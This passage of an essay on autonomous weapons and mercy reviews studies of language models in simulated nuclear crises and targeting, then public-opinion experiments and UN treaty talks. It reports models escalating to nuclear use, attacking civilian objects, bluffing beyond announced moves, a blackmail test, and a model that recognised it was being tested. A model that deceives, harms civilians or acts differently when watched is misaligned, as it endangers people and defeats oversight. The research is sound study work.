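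Payne, who works at King's College London, had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first.

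In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Share of its games in which each model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |

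To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 accidentally reached all-out war twice, both times when the simulation did this to an already extreme action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Eight of the actions were concessions, from a minimal one up to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

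The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, roughly in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. The instructions gave one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison, and many people who would never harm anyone launch nuclear strikes in computer games. Refusing to concede is also only loosely related to mercy, since a chess player who never resigns is not being cruel to his opponent.

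GPT-5.2's behavior is more relevant. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost all four games it played against the other two models. In one of these, it wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral while it had conventional responses left. The rules did not require this restraint, which put it at a disadvantage. But the reason it gave was the danger of escalation, and a cautious general with no feeling for the enemy could have given the same reason.

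The restraint also depended on the scenario. When the game had a deadline at which the side that was behind would lose for good, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, which ends at 1,000. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne concludes that training gives such a model a high threshold for escalation that pressure can overcome, though he cannot prove that training caused the initial restraint.

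Payne also suggests that the human taboo on nuclear weapons rests partly on fear, which the models may lack. This complicates the argument that machines are safer because they do not panic. Fear of what a war might become can also restrain leaders, as he thinks it did Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a machine without fear would lack that restraint.

### Simulated targeting

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions of the world. These choices are closer to a decision about one building or one person than nuclear strategy is. His measures included how often a model attacked civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids, and a score for how much civilian harm it would accept.

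All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a harm score of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Even if an army picked one of these models for other reasons, such as price, its choice would affect how many civilians it endangered.

The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the conflicts to 27.7 in the later ones. Arkin's governor would not drift like this, because its limits stay the same until somebody changes them. People also drift, as the officials who ran the American drone programme did. The study compared the models with each other, not with officers, so it does not show whether a human staff would have done better.

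Drinkall tested ordinary public versions of the models, all of which now have successors, and he does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. One such version is Defense Llama, a Meta model that Scale AI adapted for military planning. It proposes courses of action to people, so the closest real counterpart to these experiments is software that advises a commander, not a weapon that fires. Bad advice can still lead to civilian deaths if a tired officer approves it in a few seconds.

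Another weakness of simulations is that models may recognise them. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail test because the finished version recognised too often that it was being tested and never blackmailed anyone. A model may behave well in a simulated war because it has noticed the simulation, or behave worse than it would in reality because it treats the war as a game it is supposed to win.

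### From kind words to restrained decisions

None of these studies measured both compassionate writing and choices about force, so together they give only indirect evidence that language models write compassionately but use force ruthlessly. The nearest comparison is between two related OpenAI models. GPT-4 wrote more compassionately than crisis volunteers, and GPT-4o, a later model, attacked civilian objects in Drinkall's simulations. But GPT-4 had instructions to comfort someone and GPT-4o was playing a state in a conflict, so the difference in their behavior may come from the tasks they were given.

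Still, the comparison is enough to show that a language model's skill with sympathetic words is poor evidence of restraint. If a person had written GPT-4's messages, we would reasonably expect that person to be reluctant to hurt people, because people's kind words and kind acts often both come from concern for others. A language model can learn the words from text whether or not it has learned anything that would restrain it.

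Payne's games allow a more direct comparison, because the models announced an intention before each move. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84% of its less aggressive moves. In 70% of its moves in the middle of the scale, around the point where nuclear weapons come into use, it went further than it had announced. This was deception, but the game permitted and rewarded bluffing, so the figures are better evidence of the model's strategy than of whether its moral language is sincere.

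GPT-5.2's private reasoning is more revealing, because it had no opponent to deceive there. Before one of its two most extreme moves, it described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and said they avoided population centres. It did stop short of the most violent option and, unlike Gemini, never threatened civilians as such. But it used "controlled" and "limited" to describe an expanded nuclear campaign. An officer skimming a recommendation worded this way might well approve something he would have rejected in plainer terms. A model that writes considerately about civilians could therefore be more dangerous than one that writes bluntly, if its tone leads people to check its targets less carefully.

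Sensitivity to framing is the other reason to distrust good behaviour in a single test. A deadline changed GPT-5.2 from a cautious player that lost into one that turned to nuclear weapons and usually won, and a small change to Sonnet 4.5's activations more than tripled its rate of blackmail. Milgram's experiments showed that people's behaviour also shifts with circumstances. But soldiers vary, and an order that makes one of them cruel may make another refuse, whereas copies of one model under the same instructions would tend to shift together.

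Neither Payne nor Drinkall tested mercy. Payne's models could surrender, but surrendering means yielding to an enemy, not sparing one. The law already protects the civilian objects that Drinkall counted, so a model that left them alone would be obeying a rule. His count of attacks on dual-use targets comes closer, because an army may sometimes lawfully attack such targets, for example a bridge that carries both commuters and tanks. A model that left the bridge standing might be showing restraint beyond what the law requires, or it might be avoiding an attack that could be unlawful. In either case, sparing a bridge is not mercy, because mercy is shown to people.

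A test of mercy would need an individual enemy whom the model may lawfully kill and has some reason to kill. For example, a researcher could give a model control of a simulated sentry gun. The prompt would state that the law permits fire at any enemy soldier who has not surrendered and that the commander wants the hillside kept clear. It would then describe three men. The first is walking towards the gun with a rifle. The second has put his rifle down, taken off his boots and started to read a letter. The third is about to throw a grenade into a trench full of friendly soldiers.

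The third man is necessary because developers train chatbots to decline many requests to do harm. A model that refused to shoot anybody would spare the man with the letter, but it would also let the men in the trench die, which would not be mercy. If it shot the man with the grenade and spared the man with the letter, it would act as a merciful soldier does. The researcher could then add a deadline, or praise from the commander for each kill, and see how soon the model began to shoot the man with the letter. With access to the model's activations, the researcher could also steer it away from "loving" and check whether it became more likely to fire. If it did, its restraint would depend partly on something that resembled concern for the man, even if the model felt nothing.

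The scenes would have to be new, because these models learn from much of what people have published. A model that did not shoot a half-dressed man clutching his trousers might only be repeating what it had learned from Orwell.

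## What the public and governments accept

Campaigners often cite public opposition as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. Experiments by psychologists and political scientists partly show whether that opposition is based on outcomes or on principle.

### Who may decide

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, gave people in the United States and Canada short stories about life-and-death decisions. In the military story, a drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist. Either a colonel or a computer decides to fire. The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The colonel averaged 2.97 and the computer 1.69.

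The story described the colonel as compassionate and the computer as totally lacking in compassion, which may have suggested the answer to participants. When Bigman and Gray left out those descriptions, new participants gave the colonel an average rating of 2.77 and the computer 1.65. In another experiment, half of the 485 participants read instead that the missile killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. Success made both the colonel and the computer more acceptable but did not significantly change the gap between them.

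That result does not rule out a worry about outcomes, because one successful strike is little evidence about future strikes. A person who thinks computers are unreliable can suppose that this one was lucky.

Participants also rated how well the colonel and the computer could think, for example by planning, and how much they could feel pain, happiness and fear. They credited the computer with some thought but almost no feeling. Bigman and Gray estimated how much of the gap in acceptability was associated with each kind of rating. The table converts their estimates into points on the five-point scale, with small differences due to rounding. Its last row comes from a similar experiment in which a computer or a committee decided whether to grant prisoners parole.

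| Decision | Gap between human and machine | Associated with thinking | Associated with feeling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed strike, computer described as lacking compassion | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Failed strike, no mention of compassion | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Failed or successful strike, computer described as lacking compassion | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

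Feeling accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the first row but only half in the second, so the description probably did influence people. The parole experiment was the only one of the four that included questions about compassion, empathy and guilt, and feeling accounted for very little in it. Parole decisions differ from decisions to kill, but the figures are not strong evidence that people object specifically to the machine's lack of empathy.

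They also do not show that beliefs about minds cause the objection. In the military experiments, participants judged whether the decision was acceptable before they rated anyone's mind, so those who objected to the computer's decision may then have rated the computer lower on every measure. An experiment that varied only the colonel's character provides better evidence. Participants found him more acceptable when the story gave him strong feelings (an average of 3.24) than weak ones (2.76). The unfeeling colonel resembles the rule-following sociopath whom Purves and colleagues describe, and the public seems to share some of their unease about him. But the colonel's ability to think mattered about as much, with averages of 3.27 when it was strong and 2.71 when it was weak.

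Bigman and Gray also tested whether seeming to have feelings would make a machine more acceptable as a decision-maker. Participants listened to a hospital computer that would decide whether to perform a risky operation on an injured child. They did not find it significantly more acceptable when it spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions than when it spoke flatly and denied having any. But they hardly believed the claim, rating the expressive computer's capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out of 5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would judge a machine they believed could feel.

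### Blame for holding fire

In other experiments, participants judged whether the decision itself was right. For *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz borrowed the plot of a film in which a missile could kill terrorists about to carry out a suicide bombing, but could also kill a child nearby. Commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the attack.

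Of the 720 participants in the first study, 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Malle and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Among the rest, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch, compared with 20% and 28% for the machines.

Participants expected the same conduct from machines as from humans. In two later studies, when asked in advance what should happen, between 80% and 83% wanted the missile launched, whoever was deciding. Malle and colleagues think people excused the pilot for launching because he was following orders, and blamed him for cancelling because he was disobeying them. Their third study weakly supports this explanation. On a 100-point scale, an ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching,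 but only 8.5 points more if his commanders had left the decision to him. The difference between these two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance.

These answers are evidence against the view that the public will defend mercy. People blamed the pilot who cancelled more than the pilot who fired, although cancelling gave the child a better chance of living. The child was a bystander and cancelling put the bombers' intended victims at risk, so the case differs from mercy to an enemy. But the participants' complaint is much like the sergeant's at Anzio. If the difference is real, a machine that held back might face less criticism than a soldier who did.

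Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, likewise conclude that people hold human and artificial agents to the same norms. This is compatible with what Bigman and Gray found, because someone can think that a computer should follow the same rules as a colonel and also that nobody should have let the computer decide.

### Whether accuracy changes people's minds

Simple polls cannot show whether people oppose autonomous weapons because they fear mistakes or because they object in principle. An early American poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% opposed them. In *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), fellow political scientist Michael Horowitz objects that such questions mix views about autonomy with views about weapons. A pacifist, for example, would oppose any gun,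 autonomous or not.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, reduced this problem by making people choose between two weapons. They asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander can use a drone with a remote pilot or one that selects its own target. Different groups read different information about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

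Of the people given no information about risk, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as changes in the odds, which are the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not. For this group, the odds were 7/93, or about 0.075. Converted from odds, the shares in the other groups were roughly as follows.

- Equal risks: 0.075 × 2.0 = 0.15, or about 13%
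- Modestly higher risk with the piloted drone: 0.15 × 10.2 = 1.5, or about 60%
- Much higher risk with the piloted drone: 1.5 × 1.24 = 1.9, or about 65%

The last increase could be due to chance, but the one before it is very large. Many people who prefer a human pilot will give up that preference to protect civilians.

People who would accept autonomous weapons that saved enough lives may still object to them in principle, as Leveringhaus and Purves and colleagues do. The group with equal risks is a better test of whether such an objection exists, and nearly nine in ten of that group still wanted the pilot. Some may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. Yet even those who guessed that the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the pilot, so something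 besides expected accuracy seems to matter to them. It could be a moral conviction or just a preference for what is familiar.

About a third of respondents kept the pilot despite a much higher risk to civilians. They come closest to the strict in-principle view, though they were not asked whether they were thinking of mercy.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested concern for dignity. A month later they asked 836 of the same people whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. They found only limited evidence that people who scored higher on these questions were more opposed to the autonomous drone. The score is an imprecise measure, because a person can believe that terrorists deserve dignity without thinking that the drone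 violates it. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no clear difference.

People's answers also depend on whether they compare a human and a machine directly. Bigman and Gray asked participants to choose whether a doctor or a computer should make a decision about surgery. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer, and when the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But when separate groups each rated only the doctor or only the computer, the higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. A government that announced a very accurate weapon might therefore gain little support unless it also publicised its soldiers' mistakes, which most governments are reluctant to do.

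Most of these experiments had American participants. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a newer experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected respondents similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect, which is some evidence that earlier results did not depend on the enemy being hated. Chinese respondents were the most supportive.

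The largest recent survey is Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country supported the last use least. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy, which was measured separately, was most closely associated with views on that use and only weakly associated with attitudes to military AI as a whole. People who thought AI was good for society were more supportive of its military uses.

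The score for principled opposition can also reflect concern about consequences. One of its three statements is that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, and a person who expects them to kill many civilians would agree with that too. It is also unsurprising that people who call such weapons unacceptable disapprove of using them.

Objections of principle get more support when people pick reasons from a list. In Ipsos surveys for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Of those opponents, 66% said in 2020 that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. However, respondents could select the moral objection without giving anything up, whereas the choice between drones made people weigh it against other considerations.

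Films may also influence the answers. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Someone who remembers *The Terminator* may call his objection moral when he mostly fears that the machines will get out of control.

### The Martens clause

Public opinion may have a legal role because of a sentence that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

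Lawyers read the Martens Clause in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Some lawyers use it to interpret rules whose meaning is unclear. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be unlawful solely because it violates the principles of humanity or the public conscience.

In 2018, Human Rights Watch based a case against autonomous weapons on the Martens Clause. It linked the principles of humanity to humane treatment, and humane treatment to compassion, and cited polls as evidence of the public conscience. This is probably the most direct way to turn a machine's lack of feeling into a legal objection. But humane treatment depends on conduct, and a weapon that spared the wounded would be treating them humanely whether or not it felt anything. The argument therefore works only if machines without compassion will treat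 people worse, or if compassion is part of humane treatment.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Campaigners had sent the court millions of signed declarations of conscience, yet the judges did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. This is a discouraging precedent for the argument that opinion polls could make a weapon unlawful.

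Under the clause, surveys can still help show that unease is widespread, extends beyond one country, and centers on machines that kill without human approval. Such evidence could help persuade states to write a treaty, or a court to interpret an unclear rule strictly.

Surveys cannot show that the public's unease about autonomous weapons is a dictate of conscience. Conscience suggests a settled conviction, and a view that reverses over a modest difference in accuracy does not look settled. But a conscientious person might change her mind for exactly that reason, because she also cares about civilians' lives. If autonomous weapons proved much more accurate, the Martens Clause could even count in their favour.

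It is also unclear whose conscience counts. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have recently been attacked or lived in a country at war. And no survey can settle whether the majority is right, including the majority in *AI in the Sky* who wanted the missile launched despite the danger to the child.

### What the Red Cross, the Holy See and states ask for

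Compassion appears in official statements, but governments rarely base a proposed rule on it. The Holy See came closest in its early statements to the Geneva talks, which said that life-and-death decisions require human qualities, such as compassion and insight, that nobody can program into a machine. Its more recent statements focus mostly on judgement. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked for greater human control. *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican document on AI, objected that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also denies that AI can genuinely feel empathy, but in a discussion of human relationships rather than weapons.

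The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its main reasons are the need to protect civilians and fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight, and an ethical concern to keep decisions to kill in human hands. In a 2018 paper on ethics, it gave most weight to human agency and dignity. An officer can exercise agency without compassion, so preserving human agency allows for compassion but doesn't require it.

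States that oppose a treaty usually make their case without arguing that empathy is worthless. The United States has argued from outcomes, saying that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. Its military policy has long called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient. The word "judgment" is convenient in negotiations because governments can accept it whether they want a person to approve every strike or an engineer to approve the design.

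### The treaty talks

According to A News, the UN expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not settle this either. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

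The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that nearly all the others support. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, and that the talks ended after four in the morning. Although Ukraine relies heavily on drones, it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

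The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol during its new two-year mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross committee called it a missed opportunity. According to A News, it pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Such votes are not binding, but they may be better evidence of the public conscience than polls, because governments have to defend their votes.

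Some observers want willing states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those treaties. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them, though it might still make the weapons less respectable.

### What a rule on human control would require

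The campaign's preferred standard is meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. According to Jungherr and colleagues, most versions require more than a person's presence. The person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the result. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds would fail at least the first requirement, even though the weapon requires his approval.

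The expert group's 2025 draft used a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It connected this with practical limits, such as limits on a weapon's types of target and on how long and over what area it operates. None of these requirements concerns feelings, which is sensible for a legal rule because an inspector can check a weapon's time limit but not whether its commander felt pity.

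Human control can still make mercy possible. An officer can spare a man only if he knows the man is there and has time to stop the attack. A treaty's details would determine how much room it leaves for mercy, as the case of the German at Anzio shows.

Suppose an officer activates a gun that will fire at any enemy soldier who enters the field in the next six hours. He understands how it works, has checked that there are no civilians in the area, and accepts responsibility for what it does. That might satisfy a loose standard of judgement and control, although he never sees the German whom the gun kills. If the standard required him to watch the field and be able to intervene, he might see the man enjoying the sun and switch the gun off, or he might think that foolish, as the sergeant did, and leave it on.

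The Red Cross committee's proposal would protect the German more firmly, because it would ban the use of autonomous weapons to target people. A person would have to choose him as a target, and could change their mind. But if he had been sitting in a tank, the proposal might allow an autonomous weapon to attack it with him inside.
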